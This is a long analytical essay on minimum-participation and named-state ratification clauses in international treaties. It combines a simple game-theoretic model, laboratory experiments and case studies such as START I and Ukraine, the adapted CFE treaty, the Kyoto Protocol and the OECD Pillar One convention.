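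The five-state game shows why a free rider might accept such a rule. A state that is sure it will be the outsider gets 8 under an any-four rule, but 0 if there is no rule and nobody joins, so it is happy to help bind the other four.

The calculation is different if no state knows in advance who will be left outside. If any four of the five states can bring the treaty into force, each state has a four-in-five chance of getting 2 and a one-in-five chance of getting 8, which averages 3.2. If any three can, the average is 2.4. If all five must ratify, every state gets 4, so equal states with an equal chance of being left outside should choose to require everyone.

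Real states differ in bargaining power. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, find that requiring full participation would be efficient, but that a country with bargaining power may secure a rule that lets it free-ride. In the five-state game, a powerful state could reject the all-five rule and insist on a rule requiring any four, intending to be the one that stays out. The others might agree, since 2 each is better than nothing. This is a problem for the case for naming, because the states most worth naming may also be the most able to keep themselves off the list.

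Climate negotiators seem to think this way. Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, surveyed delegates from around the world about a future climate treaty. Those from small countries with little bargaining power tended to want a large minimum membership, while those from industrialised countries favoured a small club of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition preferred low emission thresholds, which would let the treaty take effect without their countries.

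Requiring every state to ratify can also be a mistake when states differ. Suppose one of the five states loses 12 from restraint instead of 6. Its restraint is worth only 10 to all five together, so the group gains 16 in total without that state and 14 with it. Harstad finds more generally, in *Flexible Integration*, that letting states opt out is better when they differ a lot and each state's choice has little effect on the others. A list therefore makes most sense when the effects on others are large, which is another reason to name only the main actors.

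### What happened in the laboratory

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested whether people would choose a participation rule and then make it work. They put 72 people into groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone started with 10 units of money and could join a coalition whose members each gave up all 10. In the simplest version, each contribution paid 4.5 units to everyone in the group, whether or not they had joined.

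In each round, the group first voted on how many members the coalition needed. Everyone could see the others' votes and change their own for 60 seconds, and the most popular number became the rule. Each person then decided whether to join, and could see how many others had joined, refused or not yet decided, so people knew when the coalition depended on them. If too few joined, nobody contributed and everyone kept their 10.

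In half the groups, all six contributions were worth making, and each person ended up with 27 if everyone joined. In the other half, contributions after the third brought no benefit, so the best coalition had three members. Each member then ended up with 13.5 and each outsider with 23.5.

| | Best coalition has all six | Best coalition has three |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a coalition of any size formed | 102 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
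| Rounds in which the group chose the best rule | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Successes once it had chosen that rule | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When the best coalition had all six members, people usually voted to require everyone, and then nearly always joined. When it had three, groups chose the right rule only about half the time, and even when they did, the coalition failed more often than it succeeded.

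Those failures were mostly deliberate. Of the 31 times a three-person rule failed, 29 involved someone who had voted for a minimum of three or more and then refused to join when the coalition needed them. In 18 of those cases, that person had voted for the three-person rule itself. With the payoffs above, refusing left them with 10 instead of 13.5. McEvoy and colleagues think these people disliked seeing others get 23.5 at their expense. Some groups avoided the problem by requiring all six members to contribute, even though three would have been enough. The researchers suggest that some real treaties may set high thresholds for the same reason, and mention the convention on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic, which required all 13 parties to ratify.

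The results when everyone mattered compare well with earlier experiments that had similar incentives but no such rule, in which groups earned between 22 and about 60 per cent of the possible gains or payoffs. The lowest figure comes from *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010), in which only a few people joined a coalition whose members had to do everything that would benefit the group. Comparisons between experiments are rough, though, and each column of the table comes from only six groups playing repeatedly. The pattern held when McEvoy and his colleagues later reshuffled the groups between rounds.

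Gerber and colleagues compared fixed rules in groups of four. If all four contributed, each person got 160 per cent of their starting money. If three contributed, they got 120 per cent each and the free rider got 220 per cent. A rule requiring at least three contributors produced slightly fewer agreements than a rule requiring all four, even though one stubborn or confused person could not block an agreement under it. That difference could easily be chance. The weaker rule also led to lower earnings overall.

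People in this experiment tolerated free riders fairly often, as a substantial share of the groups with the weaker rule went ahead with three members. The two experiments therefore differ on how strongly people resent a free rider, but in both, requiring everyone to join worked well in small groups where everyone gained from the agreement. Neither included a player who would lose from the agreement, though real treaties often involve such a state.

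### Would the others really give up the treaty?

The main objection to the all-five rule is that the threat behind it is not credible. If one state refuses, the other four get 0 by giving up and 2 each by going ahead without it, so they would go ahead. The fifth state can foresee this, so it stays out and collects 8. The treaty ends up with four members, just as it would under an any-four rule.

In Barrett's 1998 model, the threat to abandon the treaty if one state refuses is credible only if the remaining states would gain nothing by going ahead without it. If a state's restraint costs it *c* and benefits every state by *d*, this holds for at most 1 + *c*/*d* states. With a cost of 6 and a benefit of 2, the limit is four states. In a group of five, one state can safely refuse because the other four would still gain by going ahead.

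Raising the cost of restraint to 9 makes the threat credible. Four members would now get 8 − 9 = −1 each, so they would rather have no treaty. But each of the five states now gains only 1 from the full treaty instead of 4. In Barrett's model, the threat can hold together even a very large group, but only if there is little to gain. In his example with 150 countries, each country's restraint costs it 149 and gives every country 1, so the threat works but each country gains only 1 from the treaty.

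The IPCC concluded that the threat to abandon a treaty would not be credible "in the vast majority of cases". It also noted that treaties usually end up with more parties than their minimum requires, so the clause can't be what keeps most of them in. Both the IPCC and Barrett suggest that the minimum often works instead as a coordination device that helps states join together. The objection about extra parties is strong against most count thresholds, which are easy to exceed. It is weaker against a full list, because support from other states can't make up for a named state that hasn't ratified.

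### When the threat holds

The objection only slightly weakens the reassurance argument. Suppose four states ratify, the fifth refuses, and the four then decide to conclude a new treaty without it. They have lost some time, but they made that choice knowing who was outside. Even if a list never changes a rival's mind, it can prevent the other states from being bound before they know whether that rival will join.

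Whether the threat is credible depends largely on the kind of problem the treaty addresses. Barrett built his model for public goods such as a stable climate, where an outsider's refusal deprives the others of some benefit but doesn't make their own efforts harmful. In a rivalry, it can do both. Suppose that in the original five-state game each member also loses 3 if any rival remains free, because the rival can now overtake it. Four members would get 2 − 3 = −1 each, so they would give up the treaty, and the fifth state knows it. The full treaty is still worth 4 to each state, so the threat can be credible even when there is a lot to gain. But this requires that any listed state's refusal would leave the others worse off with the treaty than without it.

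An agreement is easiest to sustain between two states, because if neither would restrain itself alone, each will give up the agreement when the other refuses. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) argues that the difficulty begins with three states, because if one refuses, the other two may prefer to renegotiate and carry on without it. Three states can still sustain an agreement, but each additional state makes it more likely that the rest could manage without one of them.

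Treaty law also makes the threat more credible than it is in the models. Barrett assumes that governments can renegotiate whenever they want. But replacing an entry-into-force clause requires a new agreement and usually new votes in legislatures, and the test ban's ratifiers have never done it. Nobody has to decide to carry out the threat, because the treaty stays out of force unless somebody acts. Replacing the clause is much easier in a small group, since five governments that wanted to go ahead could quickly draft a short new treaty.

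A threat to abandon a treaty might also be real because governments resent free riders. The people who blocked coalitions in the laboratory gave up money to avoid working for free riders' benefit, and governments may do the same. In the model that McEvoy and colleagues use, a person subtracts from their own gain the average amount by which the other players are ahead of them, multiplied by a number that measures how much they mind. A member of the three-person coalition would prefer no coalition if that number exceeded about 0.58. In the five-state game, where only one state is ahead, it would have to exceed 1.33. So four states would have to resent a single free rider strongly to abandon a treaty, though less strongly if several states stayed out.

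Gerber and colleagues came closest to testing the objection directly. In one version of their experiment, a group that failed to get all four members could try again with a minimum of three, and everyone knew this from the start. A strict reading of the theory predicts that such groups will fail at the first attempt and settle for three. Some did, but groups with the second chance still earned more overall than groups that started with a minimum of three. Asking for all four first therefore helped, even though the demand was not final.

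Negotiators can also give states a separate reason to join. The Montreal Protocol bans trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between parties and non-parties. Barrett credits this threat with much of the treaty's success, and notes that the parties have never had to carry it out. The threat was credible because the ban would also stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. In the five-state game, a trade penalty of 5 would reduce the free rider's payoff from 8 to 3, which is less than the 4 it would get by joining. Such a penalty can work without a list. But a few early members may be unable to impose a large enough penalty, so a minimum participation rule still helps to get enough states to join at the same time.

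Even a credible list stops protecting its members once the treaty is in force. A listed state can ratify, wait for the others to take on their obligations, and then withdraw if the treaty allows it. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not normally end only because it has fallen below the number of parties it needed to take effect. In the five-state game, the state that leaves would get 8 for as long as the other four carried on. States that fear this need both a list and rules on withdrawal, such as a long notice period or a right for the others to suspend their obligations.

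A credible threat also doesn't work on a state that prefers no treaty. The all-five rule works in the game because each state gets 4 with the treaty and 0 without it. If one state loses 12 through restraint, the treaty leaves it with −2, and it will refuse however certain it is that the others will give up. The other four could get 2 each from a treaty without that state, but they get nothing if the treaty names it.

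## The case against naming: one listed state can stop all the others

Critics of lists object to letting one government block an agreement among others. A listed state may demand something in return for its consent, withhold it because of an unrelated dispute, or never get round to giving it.

In *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, Koplow (2017), an American law professor who supports the nuclear test ban, calls each listed state's power to block that treaty a "tyranny". He reports that the negotiators knew they were giving every listed state a veto. The United States accepted the list anyway because it feared that the alternative was no treaty at all, and hoped that international pressure would eventually bring in all 44 listed states.

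A listed state can block a treaty by doing nothing, without having to vote against it or defend a refusal in public. Indonesia signed the test ban in 1996 and ratified it only in February 2012. During the talks, Indonesia had proposed a clause that required any 60 ratifications. Under that clause, its delay of more than fifteen years would not have held up any other state.

### Bargainers, opponents and states that wait

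Some holdouts are bargainers, which would accept the treaty but want something in return. Others are opponents, which would refuse any payment the rest were willing to make. Still others are waiting for another listed state to ratify first. Money can win over a bargainer, but it is wasted on a state that is only waiting. If the holdout is an opponent, the other states can only go ahead without it or give up.

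In the five-state game, a state whose restraint costs it 12 instead of 6 would lose 2 from the full treaty, so any payment above 2 would bring it in. The other four gain 16 between them, so they could easily afford this. If restraint costs that state more than 26, it loses more than 16, and the others would not pay enough to bring it in. A state that is bargaining for payment therefore differs from an opponent only in how much it would lose, and it has good reason to pretend to be an opponent.

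The list itself is part of the reason some states wait. Ratifying before another listed state has done so may be safe, but it brings no benefit yet and usually causes a government some trouble at home, such as lost time in the legislature or a fight with its own military. A state that expects another to refuse is therefore better off waiting, so one known opponent can lead several willing states to put off ratifying.

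Outsiders can't easily tell whether a state is waiting for another to ratify or using the other's refusal as an excuse. China has given private assurance that it would ratify the test ban after the United States does, but nobody can check this until the United States ratifies. Koplow notes speculation that American ratification might lead China and perhaps Israel to ratify, but he thinks India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea would still need much larger political changes.

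### What a holdout can demand

Suppose four of the five states in the original game have ratified and the fifth asks for payment. Its bargaining power depends on whether the four can drop the requirement that it ratify and go ahead without it.

| | All five must ratify | The other four can regroup |
|---|---|---|
| The holdout gets, if it stays out | 0 | 8 |
| The other four get, if it stays out | 0 | 8 in total |
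| Its refusal costs the other four | 16 | 8 |
| Least it would accept to join | Nothing | 4 |
| Most the others would pay | 16 | 8 |

Under the strict rule, if one state refuses, the other four lose everything they would have gained. The holdout could demand almost 16 from them and end up with nearly all of the treaty's total value of 20. If the four can regroup, they still get 2 each without the holdout, so they would give up at most 8.

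Letting the other four states regroup protects them from extortion, but it also raises the minimum the fifth will accept to join. Under the strict rule, a state that is bad at bargaining would join for nothing, because it gets 4 inside the treaty and 0 if the treaty fails. If the others can go ahead without it, it can get 8 by staying out and free riding, so it will want at least 4 extra to join.

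If the two sides split the gains from agreement evenly, the payment is 6 in both cases. Under the strict rule they divide 20, so each side gets 10, and the holdout needs 6 on top of the 4 it gets from the treaty. With regrouping, each side starts from 8 and they divide the remaining 4, so each again ends up with 10. The payments are equal only because of the numbers in this example, but they show that a list doesn't always raise the price of consent. A list does widen the range of possible prices, so the result depends more on how hard the holdout bargains.

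Several states can hold out at once. Each of the five could demand up to 16 from the others, so their demands could total 80, though the treaty is worth only 20. Even if just two held out for 10 each, they would be demanding 20 from three states that together gain only 12. The treaty would then fail, although all five would be better off with it.

A list adds most to the bargaining power of the states that matter least to the treaty. Without a list, the other five states have no reason to pay a sixth that does none of the restricted activity and is unaffected by it. If the treaty names the sixth state and it refuses to ratify, the other five would lose 20, which is more than any of the five could inflict by refusing. Small states seem to have made little use of this power in the test ban, since none of the nine listed states whose ratifications are still missing is a small state like Peru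 or Slovakia.

In practice, willing states can regroup only slowly once a text is final. Koplow proposes a second treaty through which they could bring the test ban into force among themselves, with each state waiving the requirement that every listed state ratify. His precedent is the 1982 law of the sea convention, which states changed through a further agreement in 1994, before the convention had entered into force. He admits that the method is cumbersome, which is why his title mentions a Rube Goldberg machine.

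### Why a deal can fail when everyone could gain

In the examples so far, everyone knows what the treaty is worth to each state, so bargaining ought to succeed. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain without transaction costs will find any deal that leaves them all better off. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider the case where each participant alone knows its own gain or loss. If all must agree and their gains and losses are independent, the chance that they approve a deal whose total gains exceed its total losses falls towards zero as the number of participants grows.

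Suppose each listed state either gains 4 from a treaty or loses 2, with equal probability, and only the state itself knows which. The treaty is worth having on average, and the gainers could compensate the losers. If there were equal numbers of each, every gainer would pay 2 to a loser. An honest gainer would end up with 2, while a gainer that pretended to be a loser would end up with 6, as long as the treaty still took effect.

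A state that would gain from the treaty can claim that it would lose, so that others pay it to ratify. This lie is risky when the list has two states, because there may be nobody left to pay, but almost safe when it has 44, because one more false claim hardly changes anyone else's bill. Every state that would gain therefore has a reason to lie. If most of them do, there isn't enough money to compensate the states that really would lose, and a single genuine refusal stops the treaty. The result concerns large groups, so it is more worrying for a list of 44 than for a list of three.

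Yet many international bodies do decide unanimously. Maggi and Morelli (2006) argue in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* that they do so because nobody can force a sovereign state to carry out a decision it voted against. In their model, joint action works only if every member takes part, and only the member itself knows whether it would gain or lose by acting. Some form of majority rule is usually best if an outside authority can enforce the result. Without one, outvoted members will comply only if they expect enough benefit from future cooperation. Unanimity avoids this problem because no member has to act against its own interest.

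Suppose that in the game, restraint by all five states brings each of them 10, and on any given issue restraint costs a state either 6 or 18. Joint restraint is then worthwhile overall if at least four states have the low cost. If each state has the low cost four times in five, independently of the others, each gains an average of about 1.97 per decision under a four-out-of-five rule, compared with 1.31 under unanimity. But an outvoted state loses 8 by complying, so it will comply only if it values a benefit at the next decision at about 80 per cent or more of the same benefit today.

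Maggi and Morelli predict that unanimity will be more common where the stakes are high and where an organisation makes decisions rarely. Both conditions fit an arms treaty, which favours lists. But the argument relies on the assumption that joint action achieves nothing unless everyone takes part. Where four states can usefully go ahead without the fifth, a count threshold lets the fifth stay outside. Nobody has to enforce a decision against it, so the main reason for unanimity no longer applies.

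*Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (Bond and Eraslan, 2007) shows that a proposer who knows that everyone must accept a proposal will make a different one, and that in many circumstances this leaves the voters better off. Earlier research on voting had concluded that unanimity was uniquely bad because it wastes information that voters have, but that conclusion depends on treating the proposal as fixed. By Bond and Eraslan's logic, a list might improve a treaty if negotiators agreed on it early and then wrote terms that all the listed states could accept, but the test ban's final list came too late for that.

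### START I and the price of Ukraine's consent

In July 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 strategic nuclear warheads each. Both had deployed more than 10,000 the year before. By the end of December the Soviet Union had dissolved, and its strategic weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined.

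American officials considered two ways to rescue the treaty, according to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), an account by an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations. The United States could conclude a protocol with Russia and let Russia deal with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, or all five states could sign. Russia preferred the first option. The other three strongly favoured the second, which prevailed after Russia failed to make the first work.

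The five states signed the Lisbon Protocol in May 1992. Article VI, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Lisbon Protocol (1992)*, required all of them to ratify, and START I would take effect on "the date of the final exchange of instruments of ratification". This was a named-state condition covering all five. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time".

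Russia's parliament approved START I on 4 November 1992, but on the condition that Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until the other three states had kept their promises, including the promise to join the NPT (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 1996). START I now could not take effect until Ukraine had both ratified it and joined the NPT.

Ukraine's government had already decided that it should give up the weapons. Soon after independence, officials had spent a day with senior missile officers reviewing what a Ukrainian nuclear force would involve. Many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service life before 2000. Replacing and maintaining them would cost billions of dollars, and it was unclear how they would help against political pressure from Moscow. The government did not make this review public. Pifer suggests that publicity might have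 weakened its bargaining position, which would make Ukraine a good example of a state hiding how little it would take to win its consent.

Parliament raised Ukraine's demands when it ratified START I on 18 November 1993. It agreed to eliminate only 42 per cent of the warheads on Ukrainian territory, and it demanded security guarantees, financial help, and compensation for the smaller "tactical" warheads that Ukraine had handed over to Russia in 1992. Washington considered these terms unacceptable, but they gave the negotiators a fairly clear list of what Ukraine wanted. The negotiators reached a settlement in January 1994 and worked out most of the remaining details the following month.

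| What Ukraine wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| Security guarantees | Assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain, deliberately not legally binding |
| Payment for the uranium in its strategic warheads | Fuel from Russia for its nuclear power stations |
| Payment for the tactical warheads | Russia's agreement to write off $400–520 million of energy debt |
| Help with the cost of dismantling | At least $175 million from the United States |

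The negotiators kept the debt write-off out of the published agreement and used a private presidential letter to record Russia's promise to compensate Ukraine for the tactical warheads. Moscow feared that other former Soviet republics would make the same demand if they heard about it. James Baker, the American Secretary of State, had a similar worry earlier about security assurances. Paying one holdout can encourage others, so it may end up costing more than the amount in the deal.

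Ukraine's parliament dropped its conditions on 3 February 1994 and ratified START I by 260 votes to 3. The treaty did not take effect for another ten months, because Russia required Ukraine to join the NPT first. When the Ukrainian parliament approved accession in November, its resolution described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons, and Russia objected. American officials suggested a covering note stating that Ukraine was joining as a state without nuclear weapons, and the two sides settled the wording a few hours before the ceremony. START I entered into force in Budapest on 5 December 1994, more than three years after it was signed. START II, a treaty with deeper cuts signed in January 1993, could not take effect until START I did.

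### Was it worth the price?

Pifer calls the outcome "win-win-win". The United States and Russia got the last warheads out of Ukraine by June 1996 and gave up fairly little in return. The reactor fuel compensated Ukraine for uranium that, in Washington's view, it had a right to be paid for. The American assurances repeated commitments the United States had already made elsewhere, and the dismantling money paid for the destruction of missiles designed to hit American targets. Given these terms, the delay of more than three years looks tolerable, particularly as warheads had begun to leave Ukraine months before the treaty took effect.

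Pifer was writing in 2011, as a participant in the deal. The bargain looks much worse for Ukraine now. The assurances included respect for its existing borders, but Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Maggi and Morelli point out that the payer may refuse to make side payments between sovereign states, just as a state may break any other promise to another. Ukraine received the fuel and money on a schedule tied to the removal of the warheads, but the assurances had to hold long after it had given up its leverage. A future holdout that knows this history will probably ask for more in advance, and may be harder to satisfy.

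### The treaty that NATO states would not ratify

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, put equal limits on the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Within a few years the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and some of its former members wanted to join NATO. In November 1999, at a summit in Istanbul, the 30 parties signed an adapted version with separate limits for each country. It also required a state's consent before foreign forces could be stationed on its territory.

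All 30 states had to ratify the adapted Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe before it could take effect, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. At the Istanbul summit, Russia had made a political commitment to withdraw its remaining forces from Moldova and Georgia. NATO's members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had withdrawn those forces, according to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*.

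The Netherlands keeps the official record of ratifications. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* lists only three: Belarus in 2000, Kazakhstan in 2003 and Russia in 2004. Ukraine completed its domestic ratification process but never deposited its instrument. Georgia and Moldova had an obvious reason to hold out because Russian troops were on their soil. Armenia and Azerbaijan may have been waiting, since their ratifications would have had no effect until the NATO members ratified.

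NATO's refusal did get some results. Russia reduced its stocks of munitions in Moldova, and in March 2006 it signed an agreement to withdraw from Georgia. But the status of both countries' breakaway regions remained unsettled, and the dispute over Russian forces there continued. Russia's parliament had already accused NATO members of inventing "pretexts" for delay. It was especially worried about Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004 and had no limits on their territory under the treaty. They couldn't join the adapted treaty until it took effect, as the Kyiv Post explains, so the delay left them without limits for longer.

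NATO states could wait, because the original treaty was still in force. In June 2007 Russia demanded that the adapted version enter into force or at least apply temporarily, along with five other concessions. It didn't get enough support, and in July President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend the original treaty from December. NATO then proposed a package in which ratification would move forward alongside a settlement over the Russian forces. These efforts stopped after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. Informal talks in 2010 and 2011 failed over the same two countries.

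Russia left the original treaty in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended it in response. In its formal notice, Russia gave three reasons: the missing ratifications, NATO's enlargement and, apparently, arms deliveries to Ukraine. Russia was already fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine, so the missing ratifications alone can't explain its decision. Graef blames a deeper failure to agree on Russia's place in Europe.

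This looks like bargaining that failed. NATO's members wanted Russia to withdraw, and Russia preferred to lose the treaty. It would also be hard to prove that NATO's members were bargaining, as they said, rather than looking for an excuse to oppose the treaty, as Russia's parliament believed.

### Bargaining without a clause

Defenders of lists can reply that powerful states will bargain however the clause is worded. A conventional arms treaty binding only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would have been useless to those four, so NATO's members could have made the same demand under any sensible rule. Russia gained similar leverage over the Kyoto Protocol, which did not name the states that had to ratify.

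Ukraine's leverage, too, came mainly from the missiles on its territory. The United States would have wanted those weapons gone even if the Lisbon Protocol to START I had required only American and Russian ratification. Pifer calls its wish to bring the treaty into force an "additional interest" in settling the matter quickly. Belarus and Kazakhstan had the same veto but were much easier to satisfy, even though Kazakhstan had 104 of the largest Soviet missiles, each able to carry up to ten warheads. Ukraine held out longer largely because it feared Russia more and its parliament was harder to manage.

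The reply is convincing for states whose participation the others need anyway. It doesn't apply to a state that had no such leverage before it was listed, or to one that won't ratify in exchange for concessions. India, for example, was not offering to join the test ban in return for money or reactor fuel.

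## The case for requiring key states without giving any one a veto

Supporters of the middle position would require ratification by some of the key states but leave room for a few of them to refuse.

A clause's *slack* is the amount of refusal it allows before the treaty can no longer take effect. A clause that requires every named state to ratify has no slack. A clause that requires any four of eight named states allows four refusals, and one that requires 55 per cent of emissions allows refusals by states with up to 45 per cent. Each refusal reduces the slack, and once a state's own contribution is larger than what remains, that state can block the treaty alone.

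### Partial lists

If states decide independently, a treaty is much more likely to take effect when it can do so without one or two of the states it names. Suppose a treaty names eight states, and each has an 80 per cent chance of ratifying within ten years. The chance that all eight ratify is 17 per cent. The chance that at least seven do is 50 per cent, at least six 80 per cent, and at least four 99 per cent. But states often refuse together, because they are allies, share an interest or are waiting for each other, so real treaties that require only some of the named states are less likely to take effect than in this example.

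The Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War between Germany and the Allies, was to take effect once Germany and any three of the five "Principal Allied and Associated Powers" had ratified it. These powers were the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan, and no single one of them could block the treaty. Germany had to be included because a peace treaty can't settle a war without the defeated side. But Germany had little chance to hold out, because the Allies kept up their wartime blockade until it ratified, two weeks after signing.

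The US Senate rejected the treaty in November 1919 and again in March 1920. If the clause had required all five powers to ratify, the treaty could not have taken effect. Instead it entered into force on 10 January 1920 with the other four, according to the U.S. State Department's annotated text of the treaty's last articles, *Miscellaneous provisions (Art. 434 to 440)*. Three days later the United States told Germany that it considered the armistice still in force between them.

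The United States then secured many of the Versailles treaty's benefits without joining it. In a separate treaty of August 1921, Germany granted the United States "all the rights and advantages" that several parts of the Versailles treaty gave the Allies. The Senate added a condition that no American could sit on the Versailles treaty's commissions unless Congress passed a law allowing it. The commissions' chairmen had a second vote in a tie. This was a normal rule, but according to the U.S. State Department, it became more important than the drafters had expected once the Americans stayed away.

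The partial list prevented an American veto, but the treaty took effect without the United States, whose president had done the most to shape it. A partial list always carries this risk because it leaves open which key states will be missing.

The League of Nations' 1931 convention limiting the manufacture of narcotic drugs to medical and scientific needs required 25 ratifications, including those of any four of eight named states: Britain, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. It entered into force on 9 July 1933, according to the United Nations' *Convention for limiting the Manufacture and regulating the Distribution of Narcotic Drugs*. TIME reported that month that six of the eight largest manufacturers had agreed to the limits, but the Netherlands and Japan had not.

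This is the best result for a partial list, since the treaty took effect in two years with six of the eight main manufacturers. Requiring all eight would have made those six wait for the other two. But the clause probably did little to persuade the six to ratify, because it required only four.

### Ten years for the third opium producer

The next drug treaty with a partial list, the 1953 Opium Protocol, did much worse. It restricted the growing of opium poppies and the opium trade. Its text, published by the UN's drugs and crime office in *United Nations Opium Conference* (1953), required 25 ratifications, including three from a list of seven opium-producing states and three from a list of nine states that manufactured drugs from opium. Neither group could therefore bring the protocol into force without the other.

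The producers also had a commercial reason to join. Once the protocol was in force, its parties could import opium only from those of the seven named producers that had also ratified it. A producer would therefore have to ratify to keep its customers among the parties, and in that market it would compete only with other named producers that had ratified.

The United Nations' *Protocol for Limiting and Regulating the Cultivation of the Poppy Plant* lists the dates of ratification. France, Japan and the United States had met the requirement for manufacturers by February 1955, and 25 states had ratified by the end of 1957. The producers delayed the protocol for another five years. India had ratified in 1954, but Iran did not ratify until December 1959, and Greece, the third producer to ratify, did so in February 1963. The protocol entered into force a month later, almost ten years after the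 conference adopted it.

The clause required ratification by any three of the seven producers, so as many as four could refuse without blocking the treaty. The Soviet Union and Bulgaria never signed, and Yugoslavia signed but did not ratify, which left India, Iran, Greece and Turkey. Once India and Iran had ratified, the treaty needed only one of the other two. Neither Greece nor Turkey could block it alone, but both held back, which had the same effect as a veto.

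In March 1962 an American envoy, the former Treasury official Gilmore Flues, visited Ankara to press Turkey to ratify the protocol. The U.S. State Department's *Airgram From the Embassy in Turkey to the Department of State* describes the talks. Majhar Ozkol, the senior official at the Turkish commerce ministry, called the protocol a good treaty, and Turkey already applied its rules at home, but he would not ratify it yet. Turkey and the United States both wanted to change the Single Convention, a broader drug treaty agreed in 1961, and Ozkol thought Turkey would find more support for changes if it had not committed itself to the protocol. He also feared that ratifying would look like giving in to American pressure.

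The talks also covered opium sales. Turkey had 350 tons of unsold opium and expected a large harvest, and Ozkol pointed out that the United States had bought 191 tons from India the year before. Flues replied that American firms might help clear the stock if Turkey lowered its price. In its account, the embassy didn't say that he made this depend on ratification. At his last meeting he offered to seek a joint move with Greece, so that Turkey "need not feel alone".

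Greece ratified the following February, which ended whatever leverage Turkey had, and Turkey ratified that July. If every named state had been required to ratify, the protocol could not have taken effect until the Soviet Union did so. Even so, the Canadian Senate Special Committee on Illegal Drugs noted in *The International Legal Environment* that by the time the protocol took effect, the Single Convention had superseded it.

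The list had also gone out of date. Iran, one of the three "producers" whose ratifications brought the protocol into force, had banned poppy growing in 1955, four years before it ratified. When it ratified, it stated that the ban would stand.

### Kyoto and the inherited veto

Under a weighted threshold, a small state's ratification can't make up for a large state's refusal, and one large state's refusal can leave little room for others to stay out.

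The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed 55 ratifications to take effect, including industrialised states with at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent of those emissions, less than the 45 per cent needed to block the protocol, so no state had a veto at the start. That changed in March 2001, when the United States announced that it would not ratify.

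| States that refuse | Slack left, in percentage points | States that could then block alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | None |
| United States (36.1) | 8.9 | Russia (17.4) |
| United States and Australia (2.1) | 6.8 | Russia, Japan (8.5) and Germany (7.4) |

Without the United States, the other industrialised states had 63.9 per cent of the 1990 emissions counted under the Kyoto Protocol, which required ratification by states with at least 55 per cent. Without Russia as well, they had only 46.5 per cent. Japan could not quite have blocked the protocol alone, but it could have done so together with Canada. This helps to explain why the others gave Japan and Canada such generous credit for their forests.

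Japan and the European Union ratified the Kyoto Protocol within days of each other in mid-2002, around the time Australia announced its refusal. By then the protocol had the 55 ratifications it required, but it did not take effect until after Russia ratified it more than two years later.

Russia got its largest benefit from Kyoto before it had a veto. The 1997 text let it emit as much as it had in 1990, but its emissions had since fallen by about a third as Soviet industry collapsed, so it had surplus allowances to sell to other countries. Those allowances lost value when the United States, the largest likely buyer, withdrew, which gave Russia reason both to hesitate and to bargain.

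After the withdrawal, Russia obtained two further concessions. In July 2001 governments allowed it to claim credit for up to about 17.6 million tonnes of carbon a year from managing its forests, and at Marrakesh that November they raised the limit to 33 million. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that this would help Russia move towards ratifying Kyoto. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005.

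Winning Russia's ratification probably took only modest concessions. Russia already had more allowances than it could use, so extra forest credits were worth little to it, and the Europeans had commercial reasons for a trade agreement. Russia was an odd state to hold a veto, because it could meet its target without cutting emissions, so its membership did little for the climate directly. Its ratification became legally necessary because of its 1990 emissions and because the United States had left.

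### Thresholds that contain a veto from the start

Twelve states signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in February 2016. If they had not all ratified it within two years, it could take effect with at least six of them, as long as those states had at least 85 per cent of the twelve states' combined output in 2013. The clause named no states, but the United States had about 60 per cent of that output and Japan about 18 per cent, so they were the only two that could each block the agreement alone.

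President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017. The remaining eleven states had about 40 per cent of the output between them, so the agreement could not take effect even if all of them ratified.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a draft tax treaty in 2023 with a similar feature. The treaty would let a country tax part of the profits that the largest multinational companies make from customers there, even if the companies have no offices there. According to the Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement*, this would affect how roughly $200 billion in profits is taxed.

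The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* gives each jurisdiction points for its share of the headquarters of the companies it covers. To take effect, the treaty needs 30 ratifications from states that together have at least 600 points. The United States has 486 of the 999 points, so the treaty can't take effect without it, because all the other states together have only 513. If the United States ratifies, the treaty needs only 114 more points, which is exactly what France, Britain and Belgium have together.

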